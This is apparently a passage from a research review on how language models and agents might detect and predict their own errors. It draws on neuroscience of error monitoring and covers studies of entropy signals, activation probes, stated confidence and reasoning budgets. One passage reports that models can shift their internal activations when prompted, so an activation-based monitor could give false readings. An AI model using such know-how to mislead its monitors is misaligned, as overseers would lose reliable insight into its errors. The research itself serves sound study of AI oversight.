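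The results don't show how well the alarm is timed. The reviewer might have helped almost as much if it had intervened just as often but at random times, and a version with random alarms would test this. Human judges found most of the suggestions reasonable. With Tongyi, two annotators both approved 80 per cent of a sample of its suggestions from BrowseComp-Plus, compared with 69 per cent for the critic.

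### Errors that come to light after the answer

In Yeung's simulations, people notice a hasty mistake because their brains keep processing the stimulus after they press the key. The probabilities that produced a language model's answer can't reveal an error in the same way. If the software always picks the most probable token, those probabilities favour the answer the model gave. To detect a mistake, the model has to compute something new after it answers.

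Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, found evidence that this happens. They gave Gemma 3 27B 7,227 trivia questions and had it state its confidence in each answer. They then showed it the answer again, asked whether it was correct, and asked for a second answer. The model rejected 32 per cent of its wrong answers and only 2 per cent of its right ones. Since 75.5 per cent of its answers were right, about 84 per cent of those it rejected were wrong. People in flanker tasks detect far more of their errors, but most of those errors are slips rather than gaps in knowledge.

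Among the wrong answers, the probabilities of the answer tokens did not predict which ones the model would reject (AUROC 0.481). The model's stated confidence predicted them moderately well (0.737), and its hidden activations at the line break just after the answer predicted them almost perfectly (0.958). At that point the model had not yet been asked whether it was right, so it was already evaluating its answer without being prompted. When Kumaran and colleagues corrupted the information about the answer, restoring these activations also restored the model's ability to detect errors.

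These figures measure how well the activations predict the model's own verdict, which still accepted 68 per cent of the errors. The second answers raised accuracy only from 75.5 to 79.2 per cent. Developers usually train a separate classifier to predict from the activations whether an answer is actually wrong.

Reasoning models have more opportunity for late processing because they often continue after reaching a first answer. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) identified 379 points at which a small model had reached a correct answer, and let the model continue four times from each. The model kept the answer all four times at 348 points and lost it at least twice at 13. At 90 points, the researchers inserted a sentence announcing a mistake and giving a wrong answer. The model was then right 32 per cent of the time when it had to answer immediately, and more often when it could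 continue reasoning. More processing can therefore undo an error, at least when researchers have inserted the error into otherwise correct reasoning.

The wording of a model's reasoning is a poor guide to whether this is happening. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that sentences beginning with "wait" or "but" were about as common after a model had settled on its answer as before. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that real changes of plan, such as abandoning a method, occurred in a minority of responses from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o and did not reliably improve accuracy. A monitor that counted words of doubt would often be reacting to the model's writing style.

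### Does entropy add anything to length?

Response time confounds many brain imaging studies of conflict, and reasoning length does the same in studies of language models. Models tend to write more on hard problems, and they also make more mistakes on them. *PEAR* (2025) found that average entropy and response length rose together in every family of reasoning models and every benchmark it examined.

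An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a model gives 100 short answers, of which 10 are wrong, and 100 long ones, of which 50 are wrong, and that average entropy is 0.2 for every short answer and 0.4 for every long one. Entropy then has an AUROC of about 0.74, close to the figure in *REWIND*, but it adds no information beyond length. Among answers of the same length, its AUROC is 0.5. *REWIND* compares right and wrong responses to the same question, but this doesn't rule out an effect of length, because the wrong responses may also have been longer.

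Response length alone can be a strong signal. In Althoubi's study, its AUROC ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended maths problems, where responses vary greatly in length, and from 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. Length also accounted for an apparent measure of doubt. Counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" gave an AUROC of 0.807 for Qwen3 8B on one maths benchmark, but after Althoubi removed the effect of length, the AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than chance.

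*U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that uncertainty carries information beyond length. The researchers used words that express doubt or certainty to find matching directions in a model's hidden activations, then measured how far the activations pointed towards doubt at the end of the reasoning. They multiplied this by the average entropy to get a score. Across three reasoning models and four benchmarks, the score predicted errors better than established methods, even after controlling for length. The combination therefore adds information that length doesn't provide, but the results don't show how much of the improvement comes from entropy.

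The confound matters less to a developer than to a neuroscientist trying to learn what the ACC computes, because a developer can use length itself as a warning sign if it predicts errors. Measuring length takes no extra computation, so any signal that does should have to predict errors better. The main drawback is that length predicts errors less well on benchmarks other than the one used for fitting, where its AUROC fell by between 0.079 and 0.220 in all eight of Althoubi's models.

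### Conflict as a working alarm

Most of these signals arrive early enough to be useful. A developer can track entropy while the model writes, and DS-MCM runs its check after the agent has reasoned but before it acts. Sampling several answers takes longer, but an agent can still do it before an irreversible step. The activations that Kumaran and colleagues studied are available as soon as the answer is complete, before a user sees it.

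Disagreement among answers separates errors from correct answers fairly well, except when the answers share a mistake, but this does not necessarily lead to better decisions. Althoubi tested this with majority voting, in which a system samples several answers and returns the most common one. Across 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, giving more weight to answers with higher confidence was never significantly better than a plain vote. The weighted vote nearly always chose the same answer as the plain vote, and when it differed it was right only 56.3 per cent of the time. These signals might still be useful for choosing which answers to check or withhold.

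A single conflict score also gives little guidance on what to do next. DS-MCM's alarm is more informative because it distinguishes two kinds of mismatch. High reasoning entropy with clear evidence suggests that the agent is misusing what it found, while low entropy with conflicting evidence suggests that it has settled on an answer too soon. Braun and colleagues divide uncertainty into ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general doubt. Their method can show which kind is strongest at each token, which could help a system choose the right response. However, they tested the overall score as a predictor of errors, so it is still unknown whether these categories lead to better responses.

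Conflict is least dependable when conditions change. Althoubi combined six signals in a formula, fitted it to one family of models and applied it to another. The formula usually still ranked answers well, but its confidence estimates could be badly wrong. On Olmo 3's answers, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.343 for a formula fitted to Gemma 3, compared with 0.097 for one fitted to Olmo 3. A developer who had set an alarm threshold on Gemma 3 would have to reset it for Olmo 3.

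Training could weaken the signal further. *PEAR* includes entropy in the training reward to make models reason more briefly. This can be a sensible way to save computation, but it directly trains models to change a quantity that a monitor might rely on.

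## Can an AI system learn to predict its own errors?

Conflict signals come from the answer a model is currently producing, but a developer can also use the model's past answers to predict errors. The developer collects thousands of questions, marks the model's answers right or wrong, and trains a predictor to estimate the chance of an error on a new question. This predictor is the machine counterpart of error likelihood. Unlike conflict, it can flag a mistake the model makes every time, such as naming Istanbul as the capital of Turkey, as long as the record contains similar mistakes.

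A predictor of a model's errors can use the text of the question, the model's hidden activations or its finished answer. A simpler option is to ask the model how confident it is.

### Predicting success from the question

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested six open models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations at the last token of a trivia question, before it had written anything, and then marked its answer. They averaged the activations for the questions it got right (μ₁) and for those it got wrong (μ₀), and took the difference:

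*w* = μ₁ − μ₀

This difference is a direction in the space of activations. The further a new question's activations lie along it, the more likely the model is to answer correctly. The method worked well with 160 examples, and it worked as well with 2,560 as with 48,540.

The researchers compared the direction with two alternatives. One was the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 100 per cent. The other was an assessor, a classifier trained on the same record, whose only input is a numerical summary of the question's text computed by an unrelated model. The researchers trained the direction and the assessor only on trivia questions. The table gives the AUROC of each method for Llama 3.3 70B.

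| Test questions | Stated confidence | Assessor | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.580 | 0.759 | 0.826 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.594 | 0.583 | 0.708 |
| Countries of cities | 0.694 | 0.672 | 0.880 |
| Olympic medals | 0.665 | 0.568 | 0.770 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.913 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 0.598 | 0.573 | 0.499 |

For the other five models, the assessor did better than the direction on trivia but worse on cities. It had probably learned which trivia topics were hard, and that helps little with a new kind of question. The activations seem to carry more general information about whether the model can recall a fact. Some models answered "I don't know" to some questions even though the prompt asked for an answer, and those questions scored lowest along the direction.

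### A predictor that knows only the kind of question

A predictor can have a good AUROC without using any information about individual answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about capital cities and gets 5 per cent wrong, then answers 100 about minor battles and gets 50 per cent wrong. A predictor based only on the kind of question would give every capital question a 5 per cent chance of error and every battle question a 50 per cent chance.

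| Kind of question | Right | Wrong | Predicted chance of error | AUROC within the kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 95 | 5 | 5% | 0.5 |
| Battles | 50 | 50 | 50% | 0.5 |

The predictor is perfectly calibrated. The 55 errors and 145 correct answers form 7,975 pairs of one error and one correct answer. The error has the higher alarm in 4,750 pairs (50 × 95), the same alarm in 2,975, and the lower alarm in 250. Counting ties as half, the overall AUROC is about 0.78. Yet the predictor can't distinguish the 50 wrong answers about battles from the 50 right ones.

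A person who had learned only what a warning cue means would have the same problem. In Brown and Braver's 2005 experiment, someone who knew that one arrow colour often led to mistakes could take more care when it appeared, but could not tell from the colour whether they had just pressed the wrong key.

Classifiers that predict a model's errors depend to varying degrees on surface cues such as the prompt's wording and length. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained classifiers to predict whether models would solve coding problems. For Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, a classifier that read the model's activations had an AUROC of 0.91, while one that used only the problem's word frequencies reached 0.86. For a distilled version of DeepSeek R1, word frequencies did slightly better than activations. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before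 Generation* (2026) found that even prompt length predicts success better than chance, and retested its classifier after removing the linear effect of length from the activations.

The problem also affects agents. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, to give its chance of eventual success after every action in simulated household tasks, text games and online shopping. The reward for each estimate was

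1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

where *c* is the stated confidence and *Y* is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. An accurate estimate earns the most on average. If 30 per cent of similar attempts succeed, a confidence of 0.3 earns 0.79 and a confidence of 0.9 earns only 0.43.

On recorded attempts, training raised the AUROC of the model's confidence from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. But a formula using only the step number and output length scored 0.79–0.86. Failed attempts tend to last longer, so a late step is more likely to belong to one. After Hathidara removed the effects of step number and length, the trained model's confidence still scored 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81 in the three settings, while the untrained model's was close to chance.

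Hathidara then had live agents attempt each task several times, which allowed comparison of attempts at the same task. From its first step, the trained agent could recognise which tasks it would probably fail. It was worse at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task, although early signs of this ability appeared in the text games. Most of what it had learned was therefore how hard each task was for it.

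### Stated confidence

Cacioli's Metacognitive Monitoring Battery asks models to judge their individual answers. Its 524 questions are divided into six tasks, based on psychology experiments, that cover learning, knowledge of one's own knowledge, social understanding, attention, executive function and asking for help. In the first five tasks, the model decides after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet on it. The withdraw delta is the percentage of wrong answers a model withdraws minus the percentage of correct answers it withdraws. For 8 of the 20 models, the average delta was at least 15 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest, at 39.4 points, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.70.

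Cacioli describes the results as an "inverted leaderboard", in which the more accurate models are worse at monitoring.

| Model | Rank for accuracy | Average withdraw delta (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | 39.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 31.6 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 18 | 5.1 |

However, the correlation between accuracy and withdraw delta was only 0.16, whereas a true inversion would make it strongly negative. With 20 models, the real correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.3 and 0.56. The battery therefore shows that accuracy is a poor guide to monitoring, but not that better models monitor worse. Cacioli also cites an earlier study in which the two rankings were exact opposites, but it had only four models, and chance alone would produce opposite rankings of four models once in 24 times.

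The learning task included six questions designed to mislead, and 17 of the 20 models got all six wrong, kept every answer and bet on every one. Self-monitoring did not consistently improve with model size. On the task about the model's own knowledge, the withdraw delta rose with size in the GPT-5.4 family, fell in the Qwen family and hardly changed in the Gemma family.

In the sixth task, the model first chooses whether to answer directly for full credit, take a hint for half credit or decline for a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 answered 98.6 per cent of the questions directly, and Cacioli concludes that they monitor their answers but don't regulate their behaviour beforehand. But answering directly earns more than taking a hint whenever the model has a better than even chance of being right. Sonnet scored 0.91 out of 1 on this task, so it had little reason to take a hint.

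Stated confidence is less useful on long tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models, since replaced by newer ones, on 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance of success before, during and after each attempt. In one version of the final review, the researchers told it to look for bugs before estimating.

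| Model | Actual success | Success predicted afterwards | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three were far too confident, and seeing the finished code did not help them tell success from failure. If anything, their estimates were slightly worse after the attempt than before, though with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code reassured the reviewer. Confidence fell during 97 per cent of Claude's attempts, but by about the same amount whether or not the attempt succeeded.

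Looking for bugs made GPT's estimates less overconfident, but it lowered them almost equally for successes (by 0.11) and failures (by 0.12). A developer could get the same result by rescaling the original estimates. Gemini's and Claude's confidence fell more on failures, which would make their estimates better at distinguishing failures from successes, but neither difference was statistically significant.

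### Does a model know more about its errors than an outsider?

The word "self-monitoring" suggests that a model has information about itself that others lack. To test this, researchers can train a model to predict its own errors, train a different model to predict the same errors, and compare their accuracy.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) tested how well Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B could predict their own and each other's errors on an exam that covers many subjects. When they saw only the question, the two models predicted about equally well, with accuracies of 77.6 and 78.2 per cent. This is a weak test, because Llama answers about 78 per cent of the exam correctly, so always predicting a right answer would do about as well. When they also saw the answer, Qwen predicted both models' errors better than Llama did, probably because Qwen knew more of the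 answers.

They also trained a much smaller model, Qwen3 8B, on the records of eight models. It predicted whether Llama 3 70B's answers were right with an AUROC of 0.849. Llama had an AUROC of only 0.584 when it was asked, without training for the task, whether its own answer was right, and its probability of "yes" was used as the prediction.

One model could predict another's errors without any information about it, because models tend to fail the same questions. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80 per cent of factual questions and 75 per cent of maths problems. They trained classifiers on each model's activations to predict errors, and found no consistent advantage in using a model's own activations across all the questions. They then tested the same classifiers only on questions that one model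 got right and the other got wrong.

On these questions, a model's own activations predicted its success better than another model's did, but only for facts. This makes sense if models remember different facts, while the difficulty of a maths problem depends mostly on the problem. For Gemma 2 9B on trivia, the advantage averaged 0.034 across the layers, which Ashuach and colleagues report as 6.8 per cent of the distance from the other model's score to a perfect one. This implies AUROCs of about 0.50 for the other model's activations and 0.53 for Gemma's own, so even Gemma's own were barely better than chance on the cases where their information mattered most. The advantage was absent in the early layers and grew in later ones, where models are thought to retrieve facts.

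*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reached a similar result for behaviour in general. Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B each learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect its own answers and the other model's. Neither was better at predicting itself. A developer can therefore replace most of a model's reports about its own errors with predictions from a separate model with a good record.

### Can models report their own activations?

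A classifier may find an error signal in a model's activations that the model can't report. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses a method based on neurofeedback to test what models can report. In neurofeedback, people see a live measure of their own brain activity and try to change it.

The researchers chose a direction in the model's activations and showed the model a series of sentences about moral or immoral behaviour. Each sentence was labelled 0 or 1 according to where the model's activations for it fell along that direction. The model then had to label a new sentence, which it could do only by working out from the examples what the labels meant.

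Llama 3.1 8B became more accurate as it saw more examples, and it learned fastest when the direction separated moral from immoral sentences. Among directions without a clear meaning, it did better on those along which the activations varied most. It did significantly worse than an ideal observer with full access to the activations. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that the model can report only a small part of its internal activity.

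The result for the moral direction has a simpler explanation, since a model could often guess the label from the sentence's meaning. A stricter test would be to give another model the same sentences and labels and see whether it did worse. Ji-An and colleagues don't claim that the method reveals more than a model's ordinary ability to learn from examples in its prompt. They also didn't test directions that predict errors, so it is unclear whether a model could learn to report those.

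The same study found that models could shift their activations along the chosen direction when asked to imitate one of the labels. The effect was much stronger when the models wrote their own sentences than when the sentence was fixed, and it grew with model size. Llama 3.1 70B sometimes moved its activations beyond their normal range. A classifier that monitors activations along a single direction could therefore give a false reading because of what is in the prompt.

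### New subjects, harder tasks and newer models

Error predictors transfer unevenly between subjects. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' direction worked on several kinds of factual question but was close to chance on school maths problems for most models. Activations do contain information about success in maths, since classifiers that Lugoloobi and colleagues trained on maths problems reached an AUROC of 0.79 for Qwen2.5-Math 7B. A predictor therefore needs training on problems from the subject it will monitor.

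Xiao and colleagues trained their general predictor on the exam, then applied it to trivia questions. Its AUROC was 0.896, as good as that of a predictor trained on trivia, but its calibration was much worse, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.105 instead of 0.023. Rescaling its confidence with 5 per cent of the trivia data reduced the gap to 0.031. Althoubi's formula for conflict signals also kept its ranking better than its calibration when applied to another family of models.

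More reasoning makes success harder to predict in advance. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested GPT-OSS 20B on maths at three levels of reasoning effort, taking the most common of five answers each time.

| Reasoning effort | Accuracy | AUROC of linear classifier | AUROC of non-linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 |

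The activations come from before the reasoning starts, so they can't reflect mistakes the model makes or corrects later. A non-linear classifier recovered much of the performance lost at high effort, which suggests that some of the information was still present in a form that a simple direction can't capture.

The two-kinds example shows another reason why a better model can be harder to monitor. Suppose a new model still gets 5 per cent of the capitals wrong but only 10 per cent of the battles. The old predictor would greatly overestimate the risk of error for battles. Its AUROC would also fall from 0.78 to 0.59, because it relies entirely on the difference between the two kinds of question, and that difference has become much smaller.

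Lugoloobi and colleagues found that human difficulty ratings predicted a model's failures less well than a classifier trained on the model's own record. They used competition problems with ratings based on students' results. The ratings were the weaker predictor although the model's activations reflected them closely (a rank correlation of 0.83 or more). At higher reasoning effort, the model also had a stronger tendency to write longer answers to problems that students found hard, even when it could solve them reliably.

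Xiao and colleagues' predictor reads text, so a developer can apply it to a model that was not in its training data. A classifier that reads activations has to be retrained for each model, because the same position in two models' activations may not mean the same thing. On Phi-3-mini, the text predictor did better than one trained on that model's own record (an AUROC of 0.876 against 0.853), and on Qwen3 32B the two did equally well. But the training data included Qwen3 8B, from the same family as Qwen3 32B, so this doesn't show how well the predictor would do on a much newer generation of models.

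Training can also make a previously useful signal misleading within a single model. Before Hathidara's training, low entropy predicted success better than the agent's stated confidence did. Training cut entropy to about a sixth, and the agent became most certain of its wording on steps from failed attempts. As a predictor of success, low entropy then had an AUROC of 0.40 in the text games and 0.43 in the shopping task, both worse than chance.

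### Comparing expected and actual results

An agent that uses tools gets a result from each action, information that a model answering a trivia question lacks. A monitor based on the PRO model would record a prediction before every action and compare it with the result.

*Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) describes a planning agent with a monitor that checks the effects of its actions. The designer lists the most important effects of each action, and the agent computes their expected values while it plans. After the action, the monitor compares these values with the state of the environment. It records any mismatch, and a separate process decides how to respond.

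The PRO model would add a probability to each prediction. The table applies the formula for negative surprise to three invented actions.

| Action | Prediction | Result | Negative surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete 12 duplicate rows from a table of 500 | 488 rows left (0.95) | 350 rows left | 0.95 |
| Run tests on code with a known bug | Tests fail (0.95) | Tests fail | 0.05 |
| Look up a price | Page shows a price (0.90) | Page shows an outdated price | 0.10 |

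The first mistake would be hard to predict from the task alone, but the monitor detects it immediately and identifies the action that caused it. This could help distinguish a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, which Hathidara's agents had difficulty doing. Both attempts begin with the same chance of success, but their results differ once one goes wrong. A direct test would be to add these comparisons to a predictor and see whether its AUROC rises among attempts at the same task.

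Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers could read the code but not run it, so they had to judge whether it looked right without seeing its results. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), a study of agents that act through a physical or simulated body, found that all eight models it tested were generally overconfident about both their current progress and their final success. It suggests that progress becomes harder to judge as a task goes on, because the agent has to check whether each new action worked and whether the results of earlier ones still hold. A PRO-style monitor would need to repeat its earlier comparisons to detect that an earlier result no longer holds.

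The other two rows of the table show errors that a monitor based on surprise would miss. The known bug is a familiar failure, so it causes almost no surprise. The outdated price matches the prediction because the agent predicted a price but not its date. More generally, an agent that has misunderstood its task can predict the wrong result and then achieve it.

A warning also has to change what the agent does. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) found cases where a model's activations strongly indicated that it needed a tool, but it answered without one. The paper describes a remedy where a classifier reads the activations and forces or blocks the tool call.

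## Can an AI system judge how much checking is worth its cost?

A predictor might give an answer a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. Whether the system should check that answer also depends on how bad an error would be, how often a check would fix it and how much time and computation the check would take. The expected value of control (EVC) theory holds that the brain makes this kind of trade-off. Computer scientists had worked out a similar calculation for machines decades earlier.

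### The value of computation

In 1952 the statistician I. J. Good distinguished reasoning that ignores its own cost from reasoning that takes it into account. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman formalized the second kind in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (1989). They defined the expected value of computation, also abbreviated EVC, as the improvement in the expected result minus the cost of the extra computation.

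Their example is a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. A program has to recommend whether to put her on a ventilator. With more time, it can estimate the probability of respiratory failure more accurately, but if her breathing is failing, delay raises the risk of cardiac arrest. Suppose the ventilator is the better choice whenever the probability is above 0.3. If the estimate is already 0.9 and more computation could only move it to somewhere between 0.8 and 0.95, it can't change the recommendation, so it has no benefit. If the estimate is 0.35, more computation might change the recommendation.

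Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave the idea its standard form in 1991. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write the value of computation in a form equivalent to this:

VOC(*c*, *b*) = E[maxₐ *U*(*a* | *b*′) − maxₐ *U*(*a* | *b*)] − cost(*c*)

Here *b* is what the system believes now, *b*′ is what it will believe after computation *c*, and *U*(*a* | *b*) is the expected payoff of action *a* given those beliefs. E averages over the possible results of *c*. The system performs the computation with the highest value, and when none has a positive value, it stops and acts.

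Lieder and colleagues call the brain's problem of choosing control signals "formally equivalent" to this one. The EVC equation gives the whole payoff of a control signal, while the VOC equation gives the improvement over acting immediately. The payoff of acting immediately is the same for every computation the system considers, so subtracting it doesn't change which option is best.

The idea worked early on in games. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1989) used it to choose which moves an Othello program should examine. The program soundly beat a standard search method that judged positions the same way, while examining far fewer positions.

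That program estimated the value of one computation at a time, a shortcut that can make a system stop too early. Suppose an agent has a familiar tool that succeeds 70 per cent of the time and a new one whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. After one successful trial, its best estimate for the new tool is 67 per cent, so it would still use the familiar one, and a single trial seems worthless. But after two successes the estimate is 75 per cent, and the chance of two successes in a row is one in three, so planning for two trials raises the expected success rate by about 1.7 percentage points. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, proved that whenever the one-step method continues computing, the best possible strategy does too, so the method errs only by stopping too soon. *Learning to select computations* (2017) avoids the problem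 by defining a computation's value to include the value of later computations.

Looking further ahead also takes computation. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) points out that a system with perfect judgement about what to compute may do worse than one with no such judgement, because it can do more work to reach the same decision. A practical system needs to estimate the value of a check using much less computation than the check itself.

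### When a check pays

Suppose an answer is wrong with probability 0.2, an error loses 10 units of value, and a check uses 1 unit and repairs 60 per cent of errors. The check prevents an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.6 × 10 = 1.2 units, so it is worth doing, with a net gain of 0.2. Now suppose the check also spoils 5 per cent of correct answers, perhaps because the model wrongly revises them. This adds an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.4 units, so the check now produces a net loss of 0.2.

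In general, the net gain is

*L*[*pr* − (1 − *p*)*s*] − *k*

where *p* is the probability of an error, *L* its cost, *r* the share of errors the check repairs, *s* the share of correct answers it spoils and *k* the cost of the check. With the numbers above, checking pays when *p* is above 17 per cent if the check spoils nothing, and above 23 per cent if it spoils 5 per cent of correct answers. Higher stakes lower the threshold, but only so far. If *p* is below about 7.7 per cent, this second check creates more errors than it repairs, so it would do harm even if it were free.

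The system may also be able to abstain or ask a person for help. The table gives the expected loss from each choice, assuming a loss of 3 for asking for help.

| Chance of error | Errors repaired | Correct answers spoiled | Answer now | Check first | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 0% | **0.5** | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 20% | 60% | 0% | 2.0 | **1.8** | 3.0 |
| 20% | 60% | 5% | **2.0** | 2.2 | 3.0 |
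| 95% | 90% | 0% | 9.5 | **2.0** | 3.0 |
| 95% | 5% | 0% | 9.5 | 10.0 | **3.0** |

The probability of error alone doesn't determine what an agent should do. The two rows with a 20 per cent chance of error call for different actions, and so do the two with a 95 per cent chance. An agent that almost certainly has a sum wrong should check it with a calculator, but one that is almost certainly wrong about a private fact, such as a customer's intentions, should ask, because thinking again will rarely help.

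A good error predictor makes checking more valuable. In the third row, checking every answer loses an average of 0.2 per answer. Suppose a predictor could divide those answers into two equal groups, one with a 35 per cent chance of error and the other with a 5 per cent chance. Checking only the first group would gain about 0.78 per answer checked.

Some real checks improve accuracy only slightly. In the study by Kumaran's group, reviewing its own trivia answers raised Gemma 3 27B's accuracy by 3.7 percentage points. That is the net gain after subtracting the correct answers the model changed to wrong ones from the errors it corrected. The review was therefore worth doing only if it cost less than 3.7 per cent of the cost of an error.

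There is also a limit to how much checking is worthwhile. Hay's group proved that the best strategy's average number of computations can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In the original example, perfect information would save at most 2 and each check costs 1, so a system that averages more than two checks per answer is checking too much.

### How models spend a limited budget

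In *TRIAGE*, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026) tested whether language models can plan their own effort. They first had each model attempt every problem separately and recorded whether it succeeded and how many tokens it used. Then they showed the model a set of about 30 problems and gave it half the tokens it had needed for the whole set. Before solving anything, the model had to choose which problems to attempt, in what order, and how many tokens to allot to each. They tested 20 models, ten of them both with and without extended reasoning, on competition maths, science, programming and expert knowledge.

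The researchers scored each plan against the recorded results. An efficiency of 0 means the plan did no better than a random order, and 1 means it did as well as a planner who knew every result and cost in advance. If a random order would solve 6 problems and that planner would solve 14, a plan that solved 8 would have an efficiency of 0.25.

The average efficiency was 0.10 when only the total budget was binding and −0.60 when the model's own limit for each problem was also binding. With 6 and 14 as the reference points, that means about 7 problems solved and about 1. The per-problem limit is severe because a model that allows 900 tokens for a problem that took 1,000 gets no credit and still uses up the 900. The length of a model's reasoning also varies from one attempt to the next, so no planner could predict it exactly.

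Even so, the models' limits were worse than an uninformed, equal split. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta kept each model's choice and order of problems but divided the budget equally among the problems, which recovered 57 per cent of the efficiency lost when the limits became binding. The failures also persisted when a set contained only problems the model had already solved, so they were not caused only by attempts at impossible problems.

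Extended reasoning usually made models more accurate but did not consistently improve their plans. It did help them recognise questions that had no answer. In ten models tested with and without extended reasoning, the share of such questions they left out of their plans rose from 26 to 47 per cent when they used it.

A model might plan badly in advance but adjust well as it works. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with maths exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions. Seven models could see every question and its point value, had one token budget for the whole exam, and could skip questions or return to them. The table shows how the tokens spent on a question correlated with its position, difficulty and value. The last column gives the share of questions that the five smaller, locally run models seriously attempted.

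| Questions in exam | Later position | Greater difficulty | More points | Seriously attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.17 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 80% |
| 10 | −0.38 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 61% |
| 20 | −0.48 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 40% |

The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given and ran short of tokens before the end. They used more tokens on hard questions, but did so less consistently when the token budget was tight. Fan and colleagues interpret this as the models reacting to difficulty while working on a question rather than deciding in advance how many tokens to use.

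The best questions to attempt are those that yield the most points per token. In one set of ten-question exams, 59 per cent of the questions that models attempted were among the best choices by this standard, the same share as expected by chance. On average, models used 32 per cent of their tokens on questions they had failed even when allowed up to 40,960 tokens for each. Some of this use may be reasonable, since a model can't always identify a question as too hard before attempting it.

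When told to plan, the models spread their effort more evenly but did not direct it to better questions. In 20-question exams, the share of questions the five smaller models attempted rose from 40 to 54 per cent, but point values still had little effect. The two strongest models, both versions of DeepSeek-V4, also did badly when the hardest questions came first and were worth the least. They scored 16 to 19 points lower than when the easy, valuable questions came first, although they could have changed the order themselves.

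### Controllers that decide when to stop

One remedy is to train the model to take the cost of reasoning into account. De Sabbata and colleagues rewarded two small Llama models according to this formula:

reward = log P(answer | question, reasoning) − log P(answer | question) − γ × length

The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises the model's probability of giving the correct answer, and γ sets the penalty for each token. Before the penalty, the reward is 1.39 for raising the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, but only 0.05 for raising it from 0.90 to 0.95. The researchers sampled four lines of reasoning for each question and trained the model on those with above-average rewards.

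For Llama 3.1 8B, this method used 32 per cent fewer tokens than a similar one that selected reasoning only by whether it reached the right answer. Its accuracy was 63.5 per cent, compared with 61.9 per cent for the other method, a difference within the margin of error. The formula requires the correct answer, so the model can't use it on a new question. Instead, the model learns habits that earned high rewards in training, much as people in Lieder's model learn the value of control from experience.

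*e1* (Kleinman, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lets the user decide how much effort the model spends on a question. During training, the prompt specified an effort level, such as 40 per cent, and the model earned a reward only if its answer was correct and its reasoning stayed under a limit. The limit depended on the average length of the model's own correct solutions to that problem, so hard problems had higher limits than easy ones. At 40 per cent effort, the limit equalled that average. The trained models matched the original models' accuracy on maths with reasoning 1.9 to 3.7 times shorter. One trained model spent about 20 per cent of its tokens on the easiest half of the problems.

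A second approach uses a separate controller and leaves the reasoning model unchanged. In *MetaCtrl*, Wen, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter controller to read another model's reasoning as it develops. At the ends of paragraphs, the controller either lets the reasoning continue or prompts the model to give a more concise version, skip unnecessary steps or finish.

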